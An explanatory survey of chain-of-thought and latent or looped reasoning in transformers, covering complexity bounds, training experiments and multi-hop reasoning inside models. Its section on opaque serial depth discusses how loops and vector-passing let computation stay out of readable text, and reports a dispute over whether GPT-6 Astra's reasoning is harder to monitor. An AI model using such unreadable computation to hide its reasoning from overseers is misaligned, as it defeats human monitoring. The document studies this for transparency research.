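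Two-layer transformers trained to decide whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, which amounts to tracking swaps of two cups, learned the task with filler tokens and seemed unable to without them, although the problem is in TC0. Earlier experiments suggest that language models also need training to benefit from filler tokens. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced a model's written reasoning with dots when they tested it, and it did worse. Goyal and colleagues trained a model from the start with up to 50 pause tokens before its answers, and it improved on questions about everyday knowledge and school mathematics.

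A model that writes only about log n tokens of reasoning before answering is also limited to TC0, because a fixed-depth circuit can do the same job. *To CoT or To Loop?* (Xu and Sato, 2025) explains how. With a vocabulary of V tokens, there are V^(log₂ n) = n^(log₂ V) possible texts of length log₂ n, which is a polynomial number. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written. The number of written steps must therefore grow faster than log n to help with the cup or town problems, while a number of layers proportional to log n is enough.

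### Loops and reasoning in vectors

A looped transformer gets more depth without more weights. Running a block of eight layers ten times gives the depth of an 80-layer model with a tenth of the layer weights. For any fixed number of loops, an ordinary transformer of equal depth can in principle do everything the looped one can, because its layers could repeat the same weights. Unlike the depth of an ordinary model, though, the number of loops can be raised after training or grow with the length of the input. The Universal Transformer introduced the idea in 2018.

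Coconut, a design that Meta researchers published in 2024, feeds the vector at the last position directly back in as the next input, instead of picking a token as an ordinary model would. Researchers often call both methods latent reasoning because the intermediate results stay as vectors and never become text.

| Method | What runs again | New information passed to the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | Nothing | None |
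| Written chain of thought | All layers | One token |
| Coconut | All layers | One vector |
| Looped transformer | A block of layers | The vectors at every position |

A vector can hold far more information than a token. In one test model that Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe, the vocabulary has 151,936 tokens, so a token conveys at most about 17 bits. Each vector has 2,048 numbers, which at 16 bits each makes 32,768 bits.

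Xu and Sato (2026), in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, compare the methods by breaking a computation into a network of small operations, some of which depend on the results of others. A model that writes its steps can do one operation per token, so it needs about as many tokens as there are operations. In each iteration, a looped transformer or Coconut can do every operation whose inputs are ready, so the number of iterations depends only on the longest chain of dependent operations. Merging eight swaps in pairs takes seven operations but only three iterations, and merging 1,024 swaps takes 1,023 operations but only ten iterations.

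With logarithmic precision and log n iterations, either latent method can therefore express all of TC1, the class that allows the same gates as TC0 but a depth proportional to log n. With (log n)² iterations it can express TC2, and so on. Written reasoning with the same number of steps stays at least one class lower. If the classes differ, as theorists believe, latent reasoning can solve more problems with the same number of iterations.

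Each loop iteration takes more computation than writing a token, because a loop recomputes the vectors at every position, while writing a token needs new computation at only one position and reuses stored results for the rest. Xu and Sato reply that the waiting time is similar, because fetching stored results leaves much of a modern processor idle. Their theorems allow a different model for each input length and vectors whose size grows as a power of n, whereas a model in use stays the same for every input length and its vectors have a fixed size.

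Written reasoning has an advantage over latent reasoning when the model picks tokens at random. Exact counting is generally intractable for problems such as finding how many ways there are to colour a map so that no two neighbouring countries match. But for some of these problems, a random method can get within any chosen percentage of the answer, with high probability and in polynomial time. Xu and Sato prove that written reasoning can carry out such methods and that, under complexity assumptions, latent reasoning can't find the exact count in some cases. They prove a similar gap for sampling from certain probability distributions. The latent models in these theorems are deterministic, though, so the advantage seems to come from the randomness rather than the use of words.

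### What trained looped models achieve

Experiments suggest that training can make good use of loops on some tasks. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026), describes a 2025 Google paper in which k layers looped L times performed nearly as well as an ordinary model with k × L layers on several reasoning tasks, which suggests that depth matters more than the number of separate weights for those tasks. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (2026) surveys other results from 2024 and 2025, in which looped transformers learned step-by-step optimisation methods and did better on inputs longer than those in training, provided the task had an iterative solution. It also raises the question of whether each loop repeats the same procedure, since the same weights can do different things to different vectors.

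Some of the most striking results come from very small models for puzzles. According to *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think* (2026), the Hierarchical Reasoning Model of 2025 has two looped parts that update at different rates, while the Tiny Recursive Model, also from 2025, uses one small network to refine both a hidden state and its current answer. The Fixed-Point Reasoning Model of 2026 stops looping once its state has settled. *Looped Actor* (2026) reports that the two 2025 models beat frontier reasoning models on benchmarks such as ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, using less than 0.01% as many parameters. Newer frontier models have long since replaced the ones in that comparison, and a small puzzle solver can't do most of what a language model does. *From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (2026) also notes that such results come from constrained domains, though developers have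 begun to build general language models with loops.

Ordinary training does not directly supervise the computation inside the loops. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) shows that a looped transformer can express a computation in which loops replace much of the written reasoning. With L loops per token, only every L-th state of the computation appears in the text. Training to predict the next token would then supervise only those states, and the model would have to learn the rest on its own. This is much harder than the permutation experiment, where the training data supplied every intermediate result.

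### How much serial computation stays out of sight

If a model must write down intermediate results to do long serial computations, people can learn something about its reasoning by reading the text. This is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of elementary operations that doesn't pass through anything a person could read. Their figures for Gemma 3 measure this for one pass. They also worked out how it grows in other designs, for L layers, T tokens and vectors of length D:

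| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) × log D |
| Coconut with C steps | C × L × (log T + log D) |
| Memory of unreadable vectors, kept between conversations | No bound in terms of L, T and D |

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

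depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17)

With 80 layers, vectors of length 8,192 and 131,072 tokens, the total is 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. Doubling the length of the text adds 80 and doubling the length of the vectors adds 320, but doubling the number of layers doubles the total. Running the whole stack k times multiplies the total by k, so a thousand steps of Coconut would bring it to almost seven million.

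They found no openly available model with written reasoning that had a depth above 17,000, and they found that depth had grown little in recent years. Developers have mostly added serial computation by having models write more. Depth figures from different methods aren't comparable. Sheffield and colleagues allow a single operation to be any function of two 32-bit numbers, so several steps of arithmetic can count as one. Under their rules, the 26 layers of the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model have a depth of at most 1,922, whereas Brown-Cohen and colleagues put the whole model at 4,490.

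The result also depends on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts many tokens at once and refines them over several rounds, also passing vectors between rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma? (2026)* puts its depth at no more than 608,016 operations if those intermediate states are unreadable, 28.6 times the bound for the matching Gemma 4 model. If they are readable, the ratio is 1.1. Sheffield and colleagues count the vectors as unreadable, even though Google researchers can often work out what they encode, but count written reasoning as readable even if reinforcement learning has turned it into gibberish. They chose this rule so that developers can calculate the depth before training, but a low figure does not guarantee that anyone can follow the model's reasoning.

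The measure came into public dispute in September 2026. Two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, The Information reported that the model used loops, which could hide some or all of its reasoning, according to *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链* by the Chinese outlet 机器之心. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, answered that the depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of earlier models. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka discusses whether loops are the cause in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026). According to 机器之心, he thinks they are not, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and so needs less text to correct them. Sheffield and colleagues consider greater depth a possible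 cause, because OpenAI's previous models may have been shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as they were. If Pachocki's statement is accurate, Astra could use a few loops but not hundreds of steps of reasoning in vectors.

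## What written intermediate steps add

A written chain of thought gives a transformer more serial steps, as do looping its layers and feeding vectors back as input, but only the chain of thought produces readable text. That text also serves as memory, because the model can attend to it in every later pass.

### Parity, one bit at a time

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. For the string 1 0 1 1 0 1, a model can write the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on:

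| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Token written | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last token is the answer, 0, because the string has four 1s. At each step the model needs only the token it has just written and the next bit, and it writes 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The work per pass is the same for six bits as for six thousand.

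Parity is the two-cup problem in another form, so in principle a model can solve it in one pass by counting. The model probably can't solve the five-cup problem in one pass, but it can solve both problems by writing intermediate steps, such as the ball's position after each swap. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that n + 1 written tokens are enough for any regular language, where n is the length of the input.

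The difficult part of the proof is finding the next bit. At step 4, for example, the model has to attend to the fourth bit. An attention head that weights all visible positions equally computes averages, so it represents a count of 4 as a fraction such as 4/10, whose denominator depends on the length of the text so far. Merrill and Sabharwal remove the denominator with a normalising operation that transformers already contain, which subtracts the mean from a vector and rescales it to a fixed length. This operation turns (4/10, 1/10, −4/10, −1/10) and (4, 1, −4, −1) into the same vector. The dot product of two such normalised vectors is exactly 1 if they encode the same number and less than 1 otherwise, so a head that puts all its weight on the highest score finds the right bit.

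### Simulating a Turing machine

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer. It has a tape divided into cells and a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, then moves left or right. A fixed table of rules determines each step from the machine's current state and the symbol under the head. A Turing machine can compute anything an ordinary program can, though often more slowly.

A transformer simulating a Turing machine can't hold the tape in its vectors, because the tape can grow without limit. Instead it writes one token per step, recording the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. In Kolaitis and Sengupta's description, the model finds the symbol now under the head by adding up all the past head moves to get the current cell, finding the most recent step at which the head was on that cell, and reading what the machine wrote there.

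Suppose a machine adds 1 to a binary number twice. The tape starts with 011, or three, in cells 1 to 3, and the head starts at cell 3:

| Step | Cell | Symbol read | Where the model finds it | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | Prompt | 0 | Left |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Prompt | 0 | Left |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | Prompt | 1 | Right |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | Step 2 | 0 | Right |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | Step 1 | 0 | Right |
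| 6 | 4 | Blank | No earlier visit | Blank | Left |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | Step 5 | 1 | Stop |

Before step 7, the head has moved left three times and right three times, so it is back at cell 3. The prompt still shows a 1 there, but the machine wrote a 0 on its last visit, in step 5. The model reads 0, writes 1 and stops, which leaves 101, or five in binary.

In Merrill and Sabharwal's version, the input has its own read-only tape. One attention head averages the past moves, the normalising trick matches cell numbers across different denominators, and an extra term in the attention score favours the latest match. This lets a transformer with a fixed number of layers simulate t steps of a Turing machine using t tokens, plus the tokens for the output.

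Simulating a Turing machine can make a chain longer than necessary, because the machine's head must move cell by cell to reach the data it needs. Leaving out constant factors, sorting 1,000 items takes about 10,000 steps on a computer that can jump to any memory address, but up to about 10 million on a Turing machine. Attention can also jump directly to earlier tokens. *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers* (Li, Svete and colleagues, 2026) proves that a chain can simulate the faster kind of computer directly. The model writes each change to memory as an address and a value, and reads an address by finding its latest entry. If addresses have w bits, each instruction takes on the order of w² tokens, or w tokens if the program never multiplies or divides. With a million addresses, w is 20, so each instruction takes about 400 or 20 tokens, again leaving out constants.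 A chain can't use many fewer than w tokens per instruction, since it takes about that many to write a w-bit number. This version needs vectors whose length grows as (log n)². With fixed-length vectors, the paper's proof requires either reasoning in vectors or an added recurrent layer.

### What each length of chain allows

The known results form a ladder:

| Tokens written for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve | Type of attention in the proof |
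|---|---|---|
| About log n | Nothing outside TC0 | Softmax |
| About n | Every regular language, but nothing that needs much more than n² time | Average hard |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P | Average hard |
| No limit | Everything a Turing machine can compute | Average hard or softmax |

The first three rows assume that the number of bits used to store each number in the network is proportional to the logarithm of the text's length. Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results in the second and third rows also rely on two small changes to the standard design. A position can attend only to earlier positions, not itself, and a layer can select part of a vector before normalising it. The upper limits hold with or without these changes.

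Merrill and Sabharwal proved only that a transformer writing about log n intermediate tokens, for an input of length n, cannot solve problems outside LOGSPACE. That limit is enough to rule out Horn-clause satisfiability if LOGSPACE is smaller than P.

Counting the comparisons a transformer makes gives an upper limit on what longer chains can compute. Each pass covers all the earlier text, so writing t tokens after a prompt of n tokens takes roughly (n + t)² comparisons, and a Turing machine can carry these out in about that much time. With t = n, the limit is about n². A chain of about n tokens therefore can't parse every context-free language (the family that covers most programming-language syntax) unless some parsing method takes only about n² time, and the best known methods are slower.

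A transformer that writes a number of intermediate tokens polynomial in the prompt length n can solve Horn-clause satisfiability, systems of linear equations and everything else in P. But the exponent makes a large practical difference, since for a prompt of 1,000 tokens, n² is a million tokens and n³ is a billion. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of passes is probably infeasible.

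### More steps, more problems

The ladder leaves open whether a slightly longer chain ever helps. Perhaps a cleverer model could squeeze every chain of n² tokens into n. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that this is impossible. Write CoT(r(n)) for the class of problems that transformers can solve with at most a constant times r(n) tokens. For any well-behaved r(n) that is at least n, and any ε greater than 0,

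CoT(r(n)) ⊊ CoT(r(n)^(1+ε))

The symbol ⊊ means that the class on the left is strictly smaller, so some problems can be solved with n^1.01 tokens but not with n. The theorem does not rely on any unproven conjecture, because it builds on the 1965 time hierarchy theorem, which shows that Turing machines can solve more problems when they have more time.

Converting between chains and Turing machines gives a coarse version straight away. A Turing machine can simulate a chain of n tokens in about n² time, so a problem that takes n³ time has no chain of n tokens, but it does have one of n³. This separates n from n³ and leaves open whether n² tokens can do more than n. Le and colleagues close the gap with padding, which means making inputs artificially longer. Suppose that n tokens could solve everything that n² can:

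1. Take any problem solvable with n³ tokens, and add n^1.5 blanks to each input.
2. The new input has a length N of about n^1.5, so n³ is about N². Measured against its own length, the padded problem takes only N² tokens.
3. By the assumption, about N tokens are enough for the padded problem.
4. Given the original input, a model can write the blanks itself and then solve the padded problem. This takes on the order of n^1.5 tokens in total, which is less than n² for long inputs.
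5. By the assumption again, n tokens are enough for the original problem.

Every problem solvable with a chain of n³ tokens would then be solvable with one of n tokens, which contradicts the coarse result. Repeating the argument shows that smaller increases, such as from n to n^1.01 tokens, also make more problems solvable. Most of the technical work is in keeping the blanks from changing the answer, because attention would otherwise include them in its averages. The method doesn't extend to chains shorter than the input.

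### How short a chain can be

The hierarchy theorem guarantees that some problems need long chains, but its examples are artificial. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for transformers with unique hard attention, the chain must grow at least in proportion to the size of the input on four familiar tasks.

Even if an attention head sees only one position, it can check whether all n bits are 1, by attending to a 0 if there is one. The proof for parity therefore has to rule out shortcuts of this kind. It starts by fixing a small share of the input bits so that they draw the attention of every head. Each vector in the network then depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c doesn't grow with n, so fixing a limited number of further bits for each written token determines that token. If the chain is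 much shorter than the input, this determines every token in it, including the answer, while most of the input bits are still free. Flipping a free bit then changes the parity but not the answer, so the answer is wrong for some inputs.

Up to constant factors, the results are:

| Task | Shortest possible chain | Length known to be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of n bits | n | n |
| Multiplying two n-bit numbers | n | n log n |
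| Median of n numbers | n | n |
| Finding whether one-way roads connect two towns | Roads × log(towns) | Roads × log(towns) |

The multiplication method taught in school takes about n² steps, so the chain of n log n tokens uses a faster method based on the Fourier transform. To find the median, the model lists the lower half of the numbers in order.

These bounds depend heavily on the type of attention. Parity, multiplication and the median are in TC0, and averaging attention can in principle compute parity without a chain. Amiri and colleagues argue that the bounds are still relevant because trained transformers struggle with tasks like these, where changing almost any part of the input can change the answer. They leave open whether another type of attention allows much shorter chains that training can also find.

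They also trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits and left out some of the intermediate parities. Keeping every third parity shortens the chain for 1 0 1 1 0 1 from six tokens to two, 0 and 0, but each pass has to combine three bits instead of one. The models succeeded at all lengths when they wrote at least about every third parity, so the chain could be shortened by a constant factor, as the theorem allows, but only a small one. Replacing the parities with dots worked much less well, even with many more dots than bits. For the median, models always succeeded with the full list but sometimes failed when it skipped every other number.

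### One long chain or many short ones

A model can write many short chains independently and take a majority vote, instead of writing one long chain. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods on a version of the connected-towns problem. The map has two separate road networks with a destination in each. The model must decide which destination can be reached from a given starting town, so a random guess is right half the time.

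One chain of polynomial length can provably always find the answer, whereas a vote among polynomially many chains of constant length does barely better than guessing. This assumes that TC0 does not contain all of LOGSPACE. A fixed-depth circuit can simulate each short chain, and the vote adds only one majority gate, so the whole procedure stays in TC0.

The simplest case is a map with two long roads and no junctions. If each written step reveals only the neighbours of one town, a chain does no better than guessing when its number of steps is less than about half the length of a road. Running a thousand such chains independently is no better than running one. The assumption about what one step reveals is a simplification, which Mirtaheri and colleagues support with experiments, but they have not proved that transformers must work this way.

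On maps with junctions, finding the route with a short chain also depends on luck. A four-layer model trained only on shortest routes did about as well as random guessing at choosing which way to turn. On a map with three options at the first fork and four at each of the next four, random guessing has a 1 in 768 (3 × 4⁴) chance of finding the shortest route, and would need about 1,770 independent attempts for a 90% chance of finding it at least once. A model that had learned to write out a whole search, including dead ends, found a valid route every time with a single longer chain.

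Three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models available by 2025 showed a similar pattern. They needed about a thousand tokens to do better than guessing, partly because they began by describing their approach, and voting across chains helped little before that point. Once the chains were long enough, adding more chains improved results more than spending the same tokens on longer ones. Long chains also take more computation per token, because each new token attends to all the earlier ones. These results are all for connectivity, and the best mix of long and parallel chains probably differs from one task to another.

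### Softmax attention, low precision and summaries

Most of the positive results above assume idealised attention and numerical precision that increases with the length of the text. These assumptions matter for the normalising trick. The dot product of the vectors for 3 and 4 is 0.997, which is easy to tell from 1. For 1,000 and 1,001, it is about 5 × 10⁻¹³ below 1, so it rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. Softmax attention would give the two positions almost the same weight.

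In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) avoid such tiny differences by writing positions in binary and using vectors whose entries are only −1, 0 and 1. Right and wrong matches then get clearly different scores. Rounding and softmax attention still introduce small errors, but the feed-forward network corrects any entry that is off by at most 1/4. With these vectors, a transformer can simulate t steps of a Turing machine using a number of tokens proportional to t plus the length of the input.

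In exchange, depth and width must grow like log t, partly because the model finds the last visit to a cell by binary search over successive layers. Any given model therefore works only up to some length. This restriction is mild. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that a common 16-bit number format is precise enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. They know of only one proof for softmax attention that uses the same weights at all lengths, and it requires a chain of thought exponentially longer than the computation it simulates.

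They also prove that if a model summarises its chain as it goes, the context it needs depends on how much memory the computation uses, not how many steps it takes. An ordinary chain keeps every step in the context, even though later steps overwrite much of what it records. In a summarised chain, the model occasionally writes down the current contents of the tape, the state and the position of the head, and continues from that summary alone. A computation of a million steps that uses only 1,000 cells could run in a context of several thousand tokens. If each stretch of new steps is about as long as a summary, the total number of tokens also stays proportional to the number of steps.

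Brösamle and Eckstein tested this by training small models to imitate a standard search procedure on very hard Sudokus. Six-layer models that summarised after every 512 tokens learned the procedure well. Models of the same size without summaries did badly when their training included chains of up to 16,384 tokens. Adding two layers fixed this, whereas switching from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. The result agrees with a theorem in which model size has to grow but precision hardly needs to, though the experiment covers only one task.

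A twelve-layer model with summaries, trained on Sudoku puzzles that needed at most 4,096 tokens each, solved 99.96% of 10,000 test puzzles and 92 of the 100 hardest, which needed between one and nine million tokens each. The search uses about the same amount of memory for easy and hard puzzles, so a long solution consists of stretches no longer than those in training. Tasks whose memory needs grow with difficulty may not divide up this way.

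### A chain that exists and a chain that a model writes

The positive theorems show only that some transformer can write a suitable chain of steps. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a model may not learn to write it, although the upper limits apply to any model that training produces. The proofs also assume that every step is correct, while long chains from real models contain errors.

In most of the successful experiments above, the training data contained correct chains from a known algorithm, such as the prefix parities or the steps of a Sudoku solver. A model facing an unfamiliar problem has to work out for itself which intermediate results to write.

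Mirtaheri and colleagues found some evidence that reinforcement learning can help with this. They started with a model that had learned to write direct routes through the road maps. It sometimes took a wrong turn, backtracked and still arrived, although its training data contained no backtracking. After four rounds of training on its own successful chains, the model wrote valid routes for 92% of maps with three forks, up from 21%, and its chains were longer. It had switched to a slower strategy with easier steps. But this method only works if the model occasionally succeeds at the start, because it needs successful chains to train on.

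## What trained models learn to do without written steps

In 2022, Chiang and Cholak found weights that let a transformer compute the parity of a string in one pass, but in practice they couldn't produce such weights by training. Transformers don't seem able to learn parity on long strings, while older recurrent networks learn it easily and compute it correctly even on strings longer than those they were trained on. Circuit classes don't explain the difficulty, because parity is in TC0.

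### Sensitivity and sharp minima

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the problem to sensitivity, the number of bits in an input that would each change the answer if flipped. Take the string 1 0 1 1 0 1. Flipping any of its six bits changes the parity, so the sensitivity is 6. If the question is whether more than half the bits are 1s, flipping any of the four 1s leaves a tie and changes the answer to no, while flipping a 0 changes nothing, so the sensitivity is 4. Averaging over all strings of a given length gives the average sensitivity:

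| Function | Sensitivity at 1 0 1 1 0 1 | Average for n bits | Average for 1,000 bits | Do transformers learn it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 6 | n | 1,000 | Not on long strings |
| Majority | 4 | Proportional to √n | About 25 | Yes, and it carries over to longer strings |
| First bit | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |

An attention head that spreads its weight over n positions computes an average, so one flipped bit moves the result by only about 1/n. For parity, this tiny movement has to reverse the answer. The transformer's normalising operation can magnify the movement enough if the vector's entries were almost equal beforehand. Hahn and Rofin prove that a transformer needs either large weights or a large magnification to express a sensitive function:

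C × average of magnification² ≥ average sensitivity / √(n log n) − H/n

C grows with the size of the weights, and H is the number of attention heads. For parity, the right-hand side grows almost as fast as √n, so a model with fixed weights needs more magnification as strings get longer. For majority, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero.

Large magnification makes the model fragile. Suppose someone nudges all its weights by a small amount in a random direction. For a transformer that answers +1 or −1, and whose vectors are more than 12 times as long as its number of layers, Hahn and Rofin prove that on long enough strings

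average squared change in the output ≥ average sensitivity / n − a small term

The small term shrinks quickly as the vectors get longer. For parity, the bound is close to 1 however small the nudge, provided the strings are long enough. A change of 1 is what we would see if the nudged model answered 0, halfway between yes and no, on every string. For majority, the bound goes to zero.

Training gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of the model's error. A set of weights that computes parity on long strings is a sharp minimum, meaning that small changes to the weights raise the loss steeply, because nearby weights compute functions much less sensitive to individual bits. Training is unlikely to reach such a minimum, though this is a plausible argument and not a theorem, since the proof covers the solutions and not the path that training takes. In Hahn and Rofin's experiments,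 the loss around trained models got steeper with longer strings for parity, but its steepness hardly changed for majority. Writing out the running parities greatly reduces the sharpness, as Amiri and colleagues point out, because each written token then depends on only two bits.

Researchers have also tried to predict which tasks transformers can extend to inputs longer than those in training. RASP is a small programming language whose operations imitate a transformer's, and RASP-L is a restricted version meant to contain only the operations that transformers learn easily. Zhou and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that a transformer tends to generalise to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length. Parity has a simple program in RASP, but they suggest that it may have none in RASP-L, which would fit the experiments. Hahn and Rofin caution that the expressive power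 of RASP-L is not well understood, which makes the conjecture hard to check for a task that nobody has managed to program in it.

### Shortcuts in logic puzzles and graph search

Researchers use the word "shortcut" for two things. The first is a method that takes fewer serial steps and still always gives the right answer, such as merging cup swaps in pairs instead of following them one at a time. The second, a statistical shortcut, relies on a feature that happens to correlate with the right answer in the training problems, and it fails when that correlation changes.

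Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, looked for statistical shortcuts in a standard generator of logic puzzles. Each puzzle is a small Horn-clause problem in which the model has to decide whether a statement follows from the given facts and rules. The number of times that statement appeared in a puzzle had a correlation of 0.43 with the right answer, and the number of rules had a correlation of 0.28. A model could therefore do better than guessing by counting instead of deducing. Vompa and Tammet added near-copies of the puzzles with similar counts but the opposite answer, which reduced the correlations to 0.08 and 0.02.

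Vompa and Tammet trained small eight-layer transformers on puzzles that needed up to six rounds of applying the rules, and tested them on puzzles from a different generator. Training the same model to answer both directly and with written steps raised the accuracy of its direct answers by about 19 percentage points on average. Adding the near-copies to this joint training gave another 7 points, but they made no clear difference without it. Vompa and Tammet suggest that a model that relies entirely on counting has nothing else to learn from when counting stops working.

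More layers helped too. With 128 layers, direct answers were about as accurate as written reasoning on puzzles of up to six rounds, though written reasoning remained better on puzzles deeper than those in training. This doesn't conflict with the conjectured limit on Horn-clause problems, since six rounds is a small fixed number. In models with more layers, it was also easier to read from the internal vectors which intermediate conclusions followed, as expected if the models were applying the rules round by round. When both designs included feed-forward networks, one layer looped eight times scored about 7 points higher than eight separate layers, which suggests that reusing weights suits a task that repeats the same operation. The puzzles were artificial, and the models received labels marking each token as a fact, a premise or a conclusion, so they didn't have to work this out from ordinary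 language.

Training can also reward a shortcut in route-finding. In the path-star task, several roads lead out from a central town, and the model must write the route from there to a given town at the end of one road. The only decision is which road to take. During ordinary training, the model predicts each town on the route given the correct earlier towns. After the first town, it can find each later one by looking up the next town along the same road, so it gets most tokens right without learning how to choose the road. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) attributes language models' failure on the task to this excess supervision, and shows that the models can learn the task when the training changes. The task is also sensitive to a single token, since changing the destination's name changes the whole route.

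### A two-hop question, layer by layer

Researchers can look for serial steps inside a model by asking it multi-hop questions, which require combining two or more facts in order. Answering "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" requires two facts, that John Lennon performed the song and that he married Yoko Ono. Lennon is the bridge entity, the answer to the first step and the starting point of the second.

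In the simplest account of how the model answers immediately, early layers retrieve "John Lennon" at the position where the song's title ends. Attention then carries this result to the end of the question, where later layers retrieve his wife. The order matters because transformers seem to store many facts in the feed-forward networks of a few neighbouring layers. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) gives the example of a model that stores the performer in its 20th layer and the spouse in its 10th. This model finds Lennon only after it has passed the layer that stores his spouse. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half of all pairs would be in the right order, and more would be if the model stored some facts in several places.

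Some direct evidence supports this account. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers copied vectors from later layers back into earlier ones. This improved the answers to multi-hop questions, as expected if the model had found the bridge entity too late to use it. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a similar question, which asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Internal features representing Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced these features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which shows that it was using the intermediate result. They also found a more direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model wasn't using only the two-step route.

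The simple account fits longer questions less well. Liu and colleagues studied questions with up to four hops in two openly available models, GPT-J 6B from 2021 and Llama 3 8B from 2024. They copied a vector from the question into a blank slot in a different prompt and checked which names the model wrote. For two-hop questions in Llama 3, the bridge entity first became readable at layer 4.6 on average and the final answer at layer 10.1, consistent with the simple account. For four-hop questions, the final answer appeared at layer 4.2, before the first bridge entity at layer 5.6.

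Liu and colleagues conclude that the early layers retrieve many related facts at once and that attention in deeper layers then selects among them. For example, a question that asks for a continent has so few possible answers that the model might have a candidate before it works through the chain. Disrupting the early layers showed that such candidates can influence the answer, and the effect was stronger in the weaker model and on longer questions. Reading names from the model's vectors gives weaker evidence, because a name can be readable from a vector that the model never uses.

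Knowing all the facts was often not enough. The following figures cover only questions for which the model answered every one-hop part correctly, and come from the counts that Liu and colleagues report:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | 44% right | 27% right | 19% right |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% right | 41% right | 41% right |

A right answer doesn't prove that the model combined the facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of a question about which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The answer is the United States, and a model may have seen her name near the country's so often that it can answer without working out the year. To prevent this, they leave out questions whose starting point and answer might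 have appeared together in training. According to Balesni and colleagues, memorised answers can account for much, but not all, of language models' success on two-hop questions without written steps.

### How much data it takes

Researchers can rule out memorised answers by inventing the facts. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) made up 500 people connected by 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on all the individual facts and a sample of multi-hop questions, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?". They then tested the models on questions outside the sample.

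There are 100 people to start from and 20 relations to choose from at each hop, so each extra hop multiplies the number of possible questions by 20. The smallest training sets that Yao and colleagues found to work grew almost as fast:

| Hops | Possible questions | Training questions that were enough | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% |
| Three | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% |
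| Four | 16 million | 2 million | 12.5% |

A model counted as successful if it answered more than 80% of the test questions correctly. The models learned something general, because the share of questions they needed to train on fell with each added hop. But accuracy rose abruptly with more training data. A model trained on one million four-hop questions got only 6.3% of the test questions right, and one trained on two million got all of them right.

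The amount of training data a model needs seems to depend more on the number of possible combinations than on the number of facts in a chain. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, the models learned four-hop questions from the same 20,000 examples that had been enough for two-hop questions. Training on shorter questions before longer ones also reduced the data needed, though the amount still grew with the number of hops.

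Inside a trained four-hop model, the bridge entities appeared in order from the shallow layers to the deep ones. The number of layers needed grew in proportion to the number of hops, and a theoretical lower bound from Yao and colleagues suggests that transformers may be unable to avoid this. Their models followed the hop-by-hop account more closely than those Liu and colleagues examined, perhaps because their training data had few other patterns to exploit. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of multi-step reasoning inside language models, warns that most evidence about how this ability develops comes from small models trained on artificial tasks.

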